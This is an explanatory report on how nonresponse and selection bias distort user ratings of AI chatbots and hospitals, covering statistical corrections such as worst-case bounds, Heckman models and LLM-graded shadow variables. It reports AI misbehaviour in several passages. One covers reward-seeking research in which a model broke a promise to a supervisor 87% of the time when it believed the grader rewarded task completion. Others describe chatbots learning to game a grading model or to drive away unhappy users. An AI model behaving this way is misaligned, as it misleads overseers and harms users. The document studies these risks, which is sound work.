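An incentive affects an optimizer only if it changes the results being optimized. Training that rewards each message based on the user's immediate reaction can teach a chatbot to encourage or discourage that reaction, but it can't directly link today's reply to the user leaving next week.

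Training over a longer horizon can make that connection, because it credits a reply with what happens over days or weeks. The effect depends on whether the reward is the total or the average score. When 100 users who would each score 3 leave the app, the total falls from 6,200 to 5,900 but the average rises. An optimizer can therefore raise the total by keeping unhappy users, whether or not staying is good for them, or raise the average by losing them.

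Selection between versions can exploit delayed effects even if each version was trained only on immediate reactions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their example is a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks. Its score could rise if it predicted clicks better or if it drove away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive *present* if the behavior it encourages would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would tend to pick up that behavior given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if the learner would not.

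In one of their tests, a simple program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The researchers set the program to learn only from the current round, so it should not learn to cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, cooperation often took over. Learners that happened to cooperate collected the later points and were more likely to be copied, although no single learner was set up to look ahead.

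A product team might run several chatbot versions and keep the one with the best average monthly score. If a version scores best because it happens to discourage unhappy users from coming back, the team will keep it, even if neither the team nor the model intended that effect.

Learning only from immediate rewards was not a complete safeguard either. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no selection between learners. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so the reward for earlier cooperation often arrived while it was cooperating again, and it credited that reward to the current move instead of the earlier one.

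The team also built a toy news recommender in which people returned more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate and its audience change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows that selection can speed up such a change, but not how common the change is in real products. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

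The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through copies of the environment, so that if one learner gives up reward now for more later, the next learner gets the later reward. It largely worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The closest equivalent for an app would be to randomly reassign users to versions every few days.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

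Selection can also favor a behavior that has no effect on the score, as long as it accompanies one that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in a trait's average = covariance(copies, trait) / average number of copies

The formula for nonresponse bias also describes selection if the number of copies of each variant replaces each person's response probability. Selection overrepresents variants that are copied often, just as a survey overrepresents people who answer often.

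In the paper's toy experiment, the reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. A separate trait correlated with quality but was not part of the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no available action displayed the trait, training could not change how common it was. Similarly, a chatbot's habit of closing off complaints could spread because it tends to appear in highly rated replies, but only if the chatbot already closes off complaints sometimes.

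Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a chatbot on very large groups of users. The standard deviation is 0.05 points for the versions' real effects on mood and 0.10 points for their composition effects, which come from changes in who responds. If the two effects are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score about 0.21 points above a typical version. Only about 0.04 points of that lead will be real, because real effects account for 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²), or a fifth, of the variance. If the versions that make unhappy users less likely to respond also tend to make them feel worse, the winner could be worse than the version it replaces.

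### Fitting the system to the people who stay

A system can also drift away from badly served users when nothing rewards it for losing them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled a service that retrains on its current users in each round:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the service's errors for that group increase. In one of their examples, recast for a chatbot, half the users want a blunt tone (−1) and half want a gentle one (+1). A user's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the chatbot's tone and the tone they want, and the share who stay is e to the power of minus dissatisfaction. After each round, the company sets the tone to the average preference of its remaining users.

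At a tone of 0, everyone's dissatisfaction is 1 and 37% of each group stays. With 100 new users per group each round, both groups level off at about 158. But this balance is unstable. If chance gives the gentle group 160 users and the blunt group 156, the tone moves slightly toward gentle, slightly more of the gentle group stays, and the lead grows by about 10% in the next round. Eventually the chatbot becomes almost fully gentle. A survey of only current users would show steady improvement along the way, as their average dissatisfaction falls from 1 toward 0. By the end, newcomers who want a blunt tone have a dissatisfaction of 4, and 98% of them leave after one round.

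Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar collapse with a program that sorts examples into two classes. Its accuracy started out high and roughly equal for two groups of the same size, but in most runs it fell rapidly for one group after about 300 rounds.

They also tested text prediction with people, using ten autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in one dialect or the other, rate their satisfaction, and report whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate who would stay, because a live experiment would have cost too much. The retention figures therefore reflect workers' predictions of their own behavior after retyping ten tweets in an assigned dialect, which they may not have spoken.

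The things that make people keep using a system do not always benefit them. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models how groups grow and shrink under different fairness rules. It notes that a user of a speaker verification system may stay if it recognizes them correctly, while a loan applicant may stay if they are approved. But an approved applicant can still receive a loan they cannot repay. Similarly, some users of a companion app may stay because it agrees with them.

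Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst-served users instead of the average user. Their method, distributionally robust optimization, ignores errors below a threshold and squares the excess above it, so large errors dominate. It works without data on who belongs to which group. In the autocomplete study, it raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, but made results slightly worse for the majority.

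However, volunteered answers can mislead this method more badly than they mislead a plain average. In the 1,000-user example, count each user's shortfall from a perfect 10 as the error and set the threshold at 4. Only deteriorating users exceed it, by 3 points. When everyone answers at the same 20% rate, deteriorating users give a fifth of the answers, so the average squared excess is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. After the update, it drops to 0.76 even though deteriorating users' scores have fallen to 2, because they now give so few of the answers. The method would treat this as harm falling by more than half. It protects a badly served group only while the data still include that group's experiences. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that bad data from an adversary can look just like a neglected minority, so a few people who leave terrible ratings for fun could have a large influence.

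### Do trained models pursue approval?

Nothing described so far requires the model to infer how its score is calculated. A model that did could be harder to control. If it inferred that missing answers did not count, it might avoid low ratings in ways that never came up in training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models behave according to what they believe their grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. The team, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behavior and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The difference between the copies measures reward-seeking:

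grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader favors it − rate when the other party favors it

The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

Researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They began with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two.

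In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the larger change was the drop to 9%. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would be graded.

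Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward by cheating. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It may do this out of habit, without any concept of a grader. Meta's chatbot may likewise have learned its farewells without seeking reward.

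In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but its code is public. The result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always measurably increase reward-seeking.

Whether a model learns to seek reward may depend on how it is trained. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favor reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it. It proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader wants helps in every kind of task, while a habit helps in only one. In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking prevails even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science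 of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

If variety matters in this way, a chatbot trained only on hearts in casual conversations would be more likely to learn habits than a general tendency to seek reward. But companies now train the same model on coding, research and conversation, so a tendency it learned from coding graders could carry over to conversation. Højmark and colleagues caution that reward-seeking depends on context, and that a model may think about graders during coding tasks but in ordinary chat rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users. Their experiments did not include feedback that people could choose not to give.

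### Reasons for doubt

An optimizer can learn from who stays silent even if few people rate a chatbot. Sparse ratings slow learning from individual replies, but a company can train a model to predict ratings and use it to score every reply, as Meta did with hearts. Lowering every group's response rate by the same proportion also leaves the score at 7.0, so the bias does not shrink when answers are rarer. Even at a hundredth of the response rates in the example, an app with ten million users would collect 21,000 answers. With that many answers for each of two versions, an experiment could detect a difference of 0.05 points between them, even if it came only from a change in who answered.

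Many companies fix the wording and timing of their survey prompts in ordinary code, which prevents the most direct kind of manipulation by the model. The conversation can still affect whether users reach the prompt, what mood they are in and whether they answer. The product team is also part of the optimizer, and it can change the prompt. Sending check-ins at random times would remove most of the chatbot's influence over timing, but not over who answers or who leaves.

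Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep their users, which discourages raising the score by driving unhappy users away. A measure like Meta's engagement breadth is a safeguard against a version that drives away a tenth of its users. It is much weaker for small groups, since losing half of the unhappiest 2% would reduce the user count by only 1%, and a small gain elsewhere could hide that loss. Williams and colleagues found that simulated training could make a model behave differently toward a group that made up just 2% of users.

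The most serious objection is that no published experiment has shown, in a deployed assistant, that training on user ratings made unhappy users less likely to answer while leaving them no better off. The Meta and OpenAI cases are compatible with this effect but have other explanations. The evidence covers only separate steps, such as selective nonresponse among patients and selection in simulations. It is not known whether these steps combine in practice, or how strongly.

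A company could run an ordinary experiment to check whether a new version makes unhappy users less likely to respond. It would record users' mood before assigning them to the old or new version, then compare response rates among those who started with low scores. If 0.1% of this group responded under the old version and the new one halved that rate, the experiment would need about 47,000 low-scoring users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one prompt per person. If low-scoring users were a fifth of all users, that would mean roughly 235,000 people per version. Some people would not answer the initial mood question either, so the comparison would still miss those who never answer anything.

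## Bounds on the true score, and transcripts as a way to narrow them

If some people never answer, an analyst can still calculate how far their answers could have moved the result. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) did this in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, a pilot study of an AI assistant that looks up medical evidence for doctors. Twenty-nine physicians and medical students in Portugal used the assistant for five working days. All nine authors are affiliated with the company that developed it.

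At the end, the team asked participants how likely they were to recommend DR. INFO, from 0 to 10. The Net Promoter Score is the percentage of promoters, who answer 9 or 10, minus the percentage of detractors, who answer 0 to 6. Passives, who answer 7 or 8, count only toward the total. Sixteen people answered, 13 of them promoters and 3 passives, for a score of 81.2. The score would be 44.8 if the 13 participants who did not answer were all passives, and 0 if they were all detractors.

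Corga da Silva and colleagues call the passive assumption conservative, although it rules out even one detractor among the 13 people who skipped the final form. Their diary data suggest that the true score lies between the extremes. Participants rated each day, from 1 to 5, how much time the assistant saved them. The 13 averaged 4.12 and those who completed the final form averaged 4.40, so it is hard to believe that all 13 were detractors. But the nonrespondents' ratings were about twice as spread out, which suggests that a few were unimpressed.

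Diary entries also fell, from 27 on the first day to 12 on the fifth. The published averages imply that at least one of the 17 people who answered on day three rated time saving at 2 or lower, while none of the 14 who answered on day four rated it below 4. Those who gave low ratings may have changed their minds or stopped filling in the diary. The team found no significant change over the week, but that test included only the 10 people who answered on all five days.

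### Worst-case bounds

The same calculation works for any score with a lowest and a highest possible value. If f is the share of users who answer, then:

average for everyone = f × respondents' average + (1 − f) × silent users' average

Only the last term is unknown. Setting it to the lowest and highest possible scores gives the lower and upper bounds. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from 1989 onward. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had tried it on surveys in 1953 but gave it up because the results were often too conservative.

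In the 1,000-user example, the 21% who answered gave an average score of 7.0, which contributes 0.21 × 7.0 = 1.47 to the overall average. The 79% who didn't answer could add anything from 0 to 7.9, so the true average is between about 1.5 and 9.4. The width of that range equals the share of users who didn't answer times the length of the scale, and collecting more answers at the same response rate does not reduce it.

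*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the idea to a 2024 election poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College, which reached about 1.4% of the voters it tried to call. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If we assume nothing about the people who did not respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Weighting respondents by age or education cannot narrow this range, because the nonrespondents in each group could still hold any view.

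High completion rates make the bounds useful. In Doncaster, 99.6% of patients who came at least twice had a final PHQ-9 score, so the bounds on their average final score are only about 0.1 points apart. At MindSpot, where 36% of final scores were missing, the bounds are about 4.0 and 13.8. Patients there started at about 12.1, so the upper bound would mean that they got worse on average. But that bound assumes every missing patient had the highest possible depression score, which is very unlikely.

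Analysts can narrow the range by ruling out such extremes, provided that they state what they are assuming:

| Assumption about the 790 silent users | Their average | Average for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10 | 1.5 to 9.4 |
| Between 4 and 8 on average | 4 to 8 | 4.6 to 7.8 |
| Up to 2 points worse than respondents | 5 to 7 | 5.4 to 7.0 |
| Same as respondents | 7 | 7.0 |

The true average, 6.2, is inside every range except the last. For the poll, Dominitz and Manski show that assuming silent voters were up to 10 points less favorable to Trump than respondents gives an estimate of 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1. Delta adjustment is similar, but it shifts the silent group's assumed answers by one chosen amount at a time.

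For someone who needs a single figure, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range, because it minimizes the largest possible error. In the example, the midpoint with no assumptions is 5.4, which could be off by at most 4.0 points. The complete-case average of 7.0 could be too high by as much as 5.5 points.

Worst-case bounds offer little help in choosing between two versions of a chatbot. If both have a 21% response rate and the same average score among respondents, the true difference in average score could be anything from −7.9 to 7.9. Lee bounds are usually much narrower, but they describe only people who would have answered the survey whichever version they used.

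### A single figure from a model of who answers

The Heckman selection model, named after the economist James Heckman, replaces the range with one number. It assumes that each user has an unseen willingness to answer and answers when it is high enough. Willingness and the score each depend partly on recorded characteristics and partly on unrecorded ones, and the model assumes that the two unrecorded parts follow a joint bell curve with a correlation r. In the simplest case, with no recorded characteristics:

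respondents' average = average for everyone + r × standard deviation of scores × λ

Here λ is how far the respondents' average willingness lies above everyone's, in standard deviations. Given the bell curve, λ depends only on the response rate, and at 21% it is 1.37. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.83, as in the 1,000-user example, a correlation of 0.32 would account for the whole error of 0.8. A correlation of 0 would leave the estimate at 7.0, while 0.6 would lower it to 5.5.

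To estimate r credibly, the analyst needs something that changes who answers but is unrelated to how they feel. Airbnb's $25 coupon is a good candidate because the company assigned it at random. The coupon raised the review rate from 24% to 37%, which lowered λ from 1.30 to 1.02, and the average rating fell by 0.07 stars. These changes imply that r times the standard deviation is about 0.25. Without the coupon the average rating was 4.48, so the estimate for all guests is 4.48 − 1.30 × 0.25, or about 4.15 stars.

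That figure assumes a bell curve, which poorly describes star ratings that bunch at five. If the guests who still gave no rating resembled those the coupon persuaded, the average would be about 4.33. With no assumption about them, it could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.8.

Medical surveys show how much the assumed curve can matter. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the interviewer's identity as the variable that affects answering, since some interviewers persuade more people to take an HIV test but don't affect who is infected. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* applies such models to a survey in which some women received a gift voucher. Among women who took the test, 27% had HIV. Filling in the missing results from recorded characteristics gave an estimate of 28%. A Heckman model based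 on the voucher gave 33%, and replacing its joint bell curve with another distribution gave 39%. The intervals around the last two estimates were wide and overlapped, so the data could not show which distribution was right.

The Heckman model in the study of Character.AI users lacked a convincing equivalent of a random coupon, because every variable it used to predict who donated chat logs, such as age and relationship status, could plausibly also affect wellbeing.

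*Selection in Surveys*, by Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, provides stronger evidence for random incentives. It uses a survey about work whose researchers could look up everyone in administrative records. They found large differences between participants and nonparticipants that the survey alone would not have revealed. Their model allows for two unobserved differences between people that affect whether they take part, while Heckman's allows for one. In their 2021 working paper, this model produced bounds or estimates closer to the truth than the other methods they tried.

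### Grading every transcript

A chatbot company also has the transcripts of users who didn't give a rating. A language model can predict the missing ratings from these transcripts, but its predictions may be wrong in ways that nobody can check. Chen and colleagues use the model's grades without assuming that they are accurate.

They treat the grade as a *shadow variable*, one that is related to the outcome but, among people with the same outcome, unrelated to whether they answer. This is almost the reverse of what a Heckman model needs. The standard example is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Researchers wanted teachers' assessments of 2,486 children, but 1,061 were missing, according to *A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism* (2019). Parents had assessed every child. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric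 Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) argues that a parent's view probably agrees with the teacher's to some extent but, once the teacher's own view is fixed, is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds.

Dellarocas and Wood used eBay sellers' ratings of buyers in much the same way. Chatbot conversations have no second rater, but a language model that grades transcripts can fill that role.

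Suppose an app has 900 users who have each had one conversation. Their experience was either good or bad, and a language model has graded every conversation as resolved or unresolved:

| | Graded resolved | Graded unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "good" | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Answered "bad" | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Silent | 250 | 400 | 650 |

Among the 250 respondents, 80% had a good experience. Imputation under the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption treats silent users as similar to respondents whose conversations got the same grade, resolved or unresolved. Of the respondents with resolved conversations, 94% answered "good", compared with 50% of those with unresolved ones. Applying these shares to the silent users gives about 435 good experiences among them, which brings the overall figure to 71%.

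The shadow variable method assumes instead that silent users' grades resemble those of respondents with the same experience. Let a be the number of silent users with a good experience for each respondent who reported one, and b the same number for bad experiences. The silent users in each column must then add up:

160a + 10b = 250

40a + 40b = 400

The solution is a = 1 and b = 9. The 650 silent users therefore include 200 who had a good experience and 450 who had a bad one. Of all 900 users, only 400, or 44%, had a good experience. Half of the users with a good experience answered, compared with 10% of those with a bad one.

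The estimate is so much lower because silent users' conversations look more like those of unhappy respondents. The model graded 80% of happy respondents' conversations as resolved, compared with 20% for unhappy respondents and 38% for silent users. If the assumption holds, most silent users must have been unhappy.

The grades are wrong for a fifth of respondents, but this does no harm if the errors are equally common among users who had the same experience and didn't respond. However, the 71% and the 44% fit the table equally well, so the only way to choose between them is to judge which assumption is more plausible.

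Five possible ratings and a yes-or-no grade give two equations with five unknowns, so many solutions fit. Chen and colleagues search these solutions for the lowest and highest possible average. The resulting range is usually much narrower than the worst-case bounds, and analysts can narrow it further by adding equations from more grading questions.

### A test on customer service conversations

Chen and colleagues tried the method on 3,300 customer service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had read each one and rated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, so the researchers knew the true average. They then simulated which customers would leave a rating. For each conversation, a language model played a person drawn at random from 2,000 profiles and estimated the chance that this person would leave one.

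Other prompts asked language models to grade the conversations. The grades correlated only weakly to moderately with the annotators' ratings, from 0.29 to 0.39. Even so, using the grades narrowed the range from an average of 2.05 points to 0.23. The middle of the range missed the true average by 0.06 points on average.

The wording of the grading question made a clear difference:

| Grading prompt | Average width of the range |
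|---|---|
| Judge as a service auditor | 0.22 |
| Judge as a typical customer | 0.24 |
| Judge as this particular customer | 0.26 |
| Was the task completed? (yes or no) | 0.16 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 0.20 |
| Quality of handling (1 to 5) | 0.26 |
| How far was the task completed? (1 to 5) | 0.31 |

Impersonal yes-or-no questions about whether the customer's problem was solved did best. Chen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A model that imitates a particular customer may predict the rating better, but it also picks up traits, such as impatience, that affect whether the customer answers at all. An auditor who asks only whether the problem was solved has less opportunity to pick up those traits. The trade-off explains why such a grade is more trustworthy, but not why its range is narrower. The same question on a five-point scale gave the widest ranges, so the topic alone cannot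 explain the result.

Because the researchers had everyone's rating, they could also check the central assumption. Among conversations with the same rating, the chance of answering differed between grades by less than 4.5 percentage points on average for every prompt. A statistical test still detected a violation in about a quarter of the prompt-model combinations. A company could not run this check on its own users because it would not have ratings from those who didn't answer.

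### From satisfied shoppers to wellbeing

The experiment was easier than measuring wellbeing, partly because the annotators and the grading models read the same text, so the models had access to everything that determined the "true" rating. But a user's depression or loneliness may never appear in a conversation about a spreadsheet.

Nonresponse was also less severe. A range of 2.05 points on a five-point scale implies that about half of the simulated customers answered. If only 0.6% had answered, as in the study of a coding chatbot, the 3,300 conversations would have produced about 20 ratings, far too few to estimate how often each grade goes with each rating. The best competing methods seem to have missed the true average by only about 0.1 points, so the gain in accuracy was around 0.04 points.

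Annotators gave the lowest rating to only 2 of the 3,300 conversations and the second lowest to 144, while 69% received a 4. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about very unhappy users, who matter most in a wellbeing survey. The method also scales up respondents to represent people who didn't answer. If hopeless users never answer, no respondents can represent them, and the equations treat their transcripts as a mixture of other people's.

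The simulation also avoided a difficulty by drawing each customer's profile at random, so the personality that affected whether a customer answered had no influence on what the customer had written. With real users, the same person writes the messages and decides whether to answer, so a withdrawn person may differ from other users in both.

The estimate is unstable when the grade is only weakly related to wellbeing. In the 900-user example, an error of one percentage point in the share of silent users' conversations graded as resolved changes the estimated share of happy silent users by about 1.7 points. If the model graded 55% of happy users' conversations and 45% of unhappy users' conversations as resolved, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points.

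Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found this problem in a study of bank loans that Bücker had co-written. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and repayment was known only for those. The study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had almost no connection to acceptance, but it had almost no connection to repayment either. Bücker's reanalysis could only place a good borrower's odds of acceptance between 1.6 and about 630,000 times those of a bad one.

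### When the text and the silence share a cause

Distress can show in a user's messages and also stop the user from answering the survey question. Nonrespondents' conversations would then look worse than those of respondents who feel equally bad, and the method would overcount unhappy users. If despondent users instead write short, neutral messages and then ignore the question, the method would undercount them.

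Chen and colleagues include a sensitivity parameter, ρ, for such violations. In the 900-user example, a and b are the odds of silence for users with good and bad experiences, meaning the number of silent users per respondent. The original assumption is that these odds are the same for both grades. The parameter lets the odds at either grade differ from the average for that experience by a factor of up to e^ρ, so ρ = 0 restores the assumption. Applied to the example, it gives:

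| Largest allowed factor (e^ρ) | ρ | Users with a good experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 44% |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 42% to 47% |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 33% to 54% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 22% to 63% |

With a factor of 2, the lower end of the range already falls to the worst-case bound, in which every silent user had a bad experience. But the range does not reach the 71% from ordinary imputation until the factor is about 2.3. A company could therefore conclude that imputation is too optimistic without believing the exact figure of 44%.

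Choosing ρ is difficult. The differences of up to 4.5 points in the customer service experiment correspond to a factor of roughly 1.1, but the shoppers in that experiment were simulated. No comparable figure exists for distressed users, for whom the violation could be much larger.

The assumption is especially doubtful if the company's software chooses whom to ask. Bücker proves that when a system selects people by a score optimized to predict the outcome, no characteristic used in the score can be a valid shadow variable. A "happiness engine" that reads conversations and requests ratings from users who seem pleased would be such a system. A grade based on the same signs of happiness would predict who was asked, even among users with the same experience. Choosing at random whom to ask would remove this problem, though users would still decide whether to answer.

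### Users who leave, and chatbots trained to please the grader

Users who have left an app produce no new transcripts to grade, and their last conversation shows at most how they were doing before they left. A cautious analyst can use grades for the users who remain and worst-case bounds for the rest. Suppose the app in the example originally had 1,000 users and 100 have left. If 400 of the remaining 900 are doing well, then between 40% and 50% of the original 1,000 are doing well.

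Training a chatbot to raise the estimate creates a further risk, because the chatbot can learn to write whatever the grading model counts as a success. For example, it might end conversations by announcing that the problem is solved. The method corrects for this if the trick works equally well in respondents' and silent users' conversations. Suppose the grading model starts to mark 40% of all unhappy users' conversations as resolved, up from 20%. Among unhappy respondents, the counts become 20 resolved and 30 unresolved, and among silent users 340 and 310. Solving the new equations still gives 44%.

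The correction fails if the trick works mainly on users who do not answer. If the grader marks another 100 silent users' conversations as resolved while respondents' grades stay the same, the estimate rises from 44% to 63%, although nobody had a better experience. Training that rewards a higher estimate would favor this change. Keeping the grading model out of training would weaken the incentive, but a team that repeatedly picked the version with the highest estimate could still select for the trick.

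## Hospital surveys and the pursuit of people who did not answer

All of these corrections depend on assumptions about people who never answered, and the company making the assumptions is usually the one that wants a high score. American hospitals have less control over how patients score them, because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, oversees a standard patient survey called HCAHPS and decides whom hospitals must ask, when and how. Hospitals have a financial reason to want good results. According to *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*, in 2022 HCAHPS scores determined 25% of the incentive payments in a Medicare program that rewards hospitals for quality.

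### Rules that hospitals cannot change

CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- Each month a survey company draws a random sample from the hospital's list of discharged patients. Every eligible patient must have a chance of selection.
- The first contact must come between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge. Reminders follow a fixed schedule, and collection ends 49 days after the first contact.
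- A hospital needs about 300 completed surveys a year, but the survey company must keep pursuing everyone in the sample after it reaches that number. Otherwise the score would come only from people who reply quickly.
- Hospitals may tell patients to expect a survey and encourage them to complete it. They may not show it to patients before discharge, try to influence the answers or offer any reward.
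- Staff who treat patients must not be able to find out who responded.

Eighteen approved companies handle 99.98% of the surveys. Hospitals hire these companies, so CMS also inspects them. CMS's *HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0 Addendum* (2026) requires them to include CMS's own team in their mailings on request, which lets the agency see what patients receive.

A hospital therefore cannot send the survey only to patients who have just thanked a nurse, but it can still choose to use mail, phone, email or a combination. The timing rule is also loose, since one patient may answer two days after leaving the hospital and another after 13 weeks.

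The survey excludes several groups, including patients whose main diagnosis is psychiatric and those discharged to a nursing home or hospice. These exclusions may be reasonable for a survey about hospital care, but a wellbeing survey that copied them would miss many of the people whose answers matter most.

### Adjusting for the patients and the method

People give different answers depending on how they are surveyed. CMS has measured this in randomized experiments, starting with one in 2006 that covered 27,229 discharges from 45 hospitals (CMS, *Mode & Patient-Mix Adj*). Elliott, Zaslavsky and Goldstein (2009) found that patients who answered by phone gave more positive ratings than those who answered by mail. For some questions, the difference was large enough to move a hospital more than 30 percentile points in the rankings. *Updated Adjustment of the HCAHPS Survey for New Modes of Survey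 Administration* (Elliott, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that phone answers were again more positive in the latest experiment, so CMS lowers the scores of hospitals that survey only by phone.

CMS also adjusts for patient mix, the patient characteristics that affect ratings but that hospitals do not control. Since 2018 these have included patients' ratings of their own mental health. Suppose patients in poor mental health rate any hospital 10 points lower than other patients do. If they make up 40% of one hospital's respondents but 20% nationally, the adjustment would add (0.40 − 0.20) × 10 = 2 points to that hospital's score.

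A chatbot company should not copy this adjustment unchanged. If a new version made users more depressed, adjusting for their current mental health would remove the harm from the score. The company could safely adjust for mental health recorded at sign-up, before the chatbot could affect it.

CMS (2008) concluded that scores need no separate correction for nonresponse after these two adjustments. Elliott, Zaslavsky and Goldstein found, more narrowly, that patient-mix adjustment already deals with any nonresponse bias that weighting could have removed. Patient-mix adjustment and weighting both assume that answers are missing at random (MAR), so neither helps if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who had a bad stay respond less often.

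### Does a low response rate distort hospital scores?

About 26% of eligible patients nationally respond to the HCAHPS survey. CMS's *Summary of HCAHPS Survey Results* (2026) gives rates of 18% in New Mexico and 34% in North Dakota. CMS's *HCAHPS Response Rate by Survey Mode* (2024) reports that in 2022–23 hospitals that used only mail averaged 22%, while those that phoned people who had not replied by mail averaged 32%. PRC, which sells patient surveys, says low response by mail is probably biasing the data because younger, non-white and maternity patients are less likely to reply. PRC has a commercial interest, but researchers have raised similar concerns.

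Mercier, Galivanche and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems survey response rates*, followed 4,804 knee-replacement patients at one institution, 31% of whom returned the survey. The surgical records covered all the patients, and 6.3% of those who did not return the survey were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 3.0% of those who did. An estimate based only on respondents would therefore put the readmission rate at 3.0%, when the rate for all patients was 5.2%.

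This is good evidence that patients with a harder recovery are less likely to respond, but it does not show that they would have rated the hospital lower. Major complications were about equally common among respondents and nonrespondents, but nonrespondents were more likely to have gone somewhere other than home after surgery. Some presumably went to nursing facilities. HCAHPS officially excludes patients discharged to nursing facilities, so its usual sample may be less skewed than this one.

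Comparisons between hospitals are harder to interpret because hospitals treat different patients. In an English survey of cancer patients, hospitals' response rates ranged from 39% to 77%, and those with higher rates tended to get better scores. But *Do Differential Response Rates to Patient Surveys Between Organizations* also found that differences in patients' characteristics explained 58% of the variation in response rates. Hospitals with low rates treated more young people and more people from deprived areas.

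In *Supplemental Items Reduce HCAHPS Response Rates*, Beckett, Hambarsoomian and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 10,099 patients to a survey of either 32 or 59 questions. The longer survey lowered the response rate by 2.9 percentage points with mail alone and by 5.6 points when phone calls followed the mailing, but adjusted scores did not change.

The result is reassuring about adding a few questions, but much less so about nonresponse in general. Suppose 40% of patients answer the short survey and 34.4% the long one. Even if the patients lost by lengthening the survey would have scored 10 points lower than those who remained, the average would rise by only 1.4 points. The experiment also provides no information about the 60% who would answer neither version.

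### Pursuing a random few

To learn about people who do not answer, researchers have to reach some of them. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a method called two-phase sampling. The researcher mails a cheap questionnaire to everyone, then uses more expensive in-person interviews to survey a random subsample of those who don't reply. The average among the people interviewed is used to estimate the average for everyone who did not reply.

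In the 1,000-user example, 210 users answered and averaged 7.0, while the 790 silent users would have averaged 5.99. Suppose the company picks 79 of the silent users at random, so that each represents ten, and gets an answer from all of them. On average, the estimate is then 0.21 × 7.0 + 0.79 × 5.99 = 6.2, the true mean.

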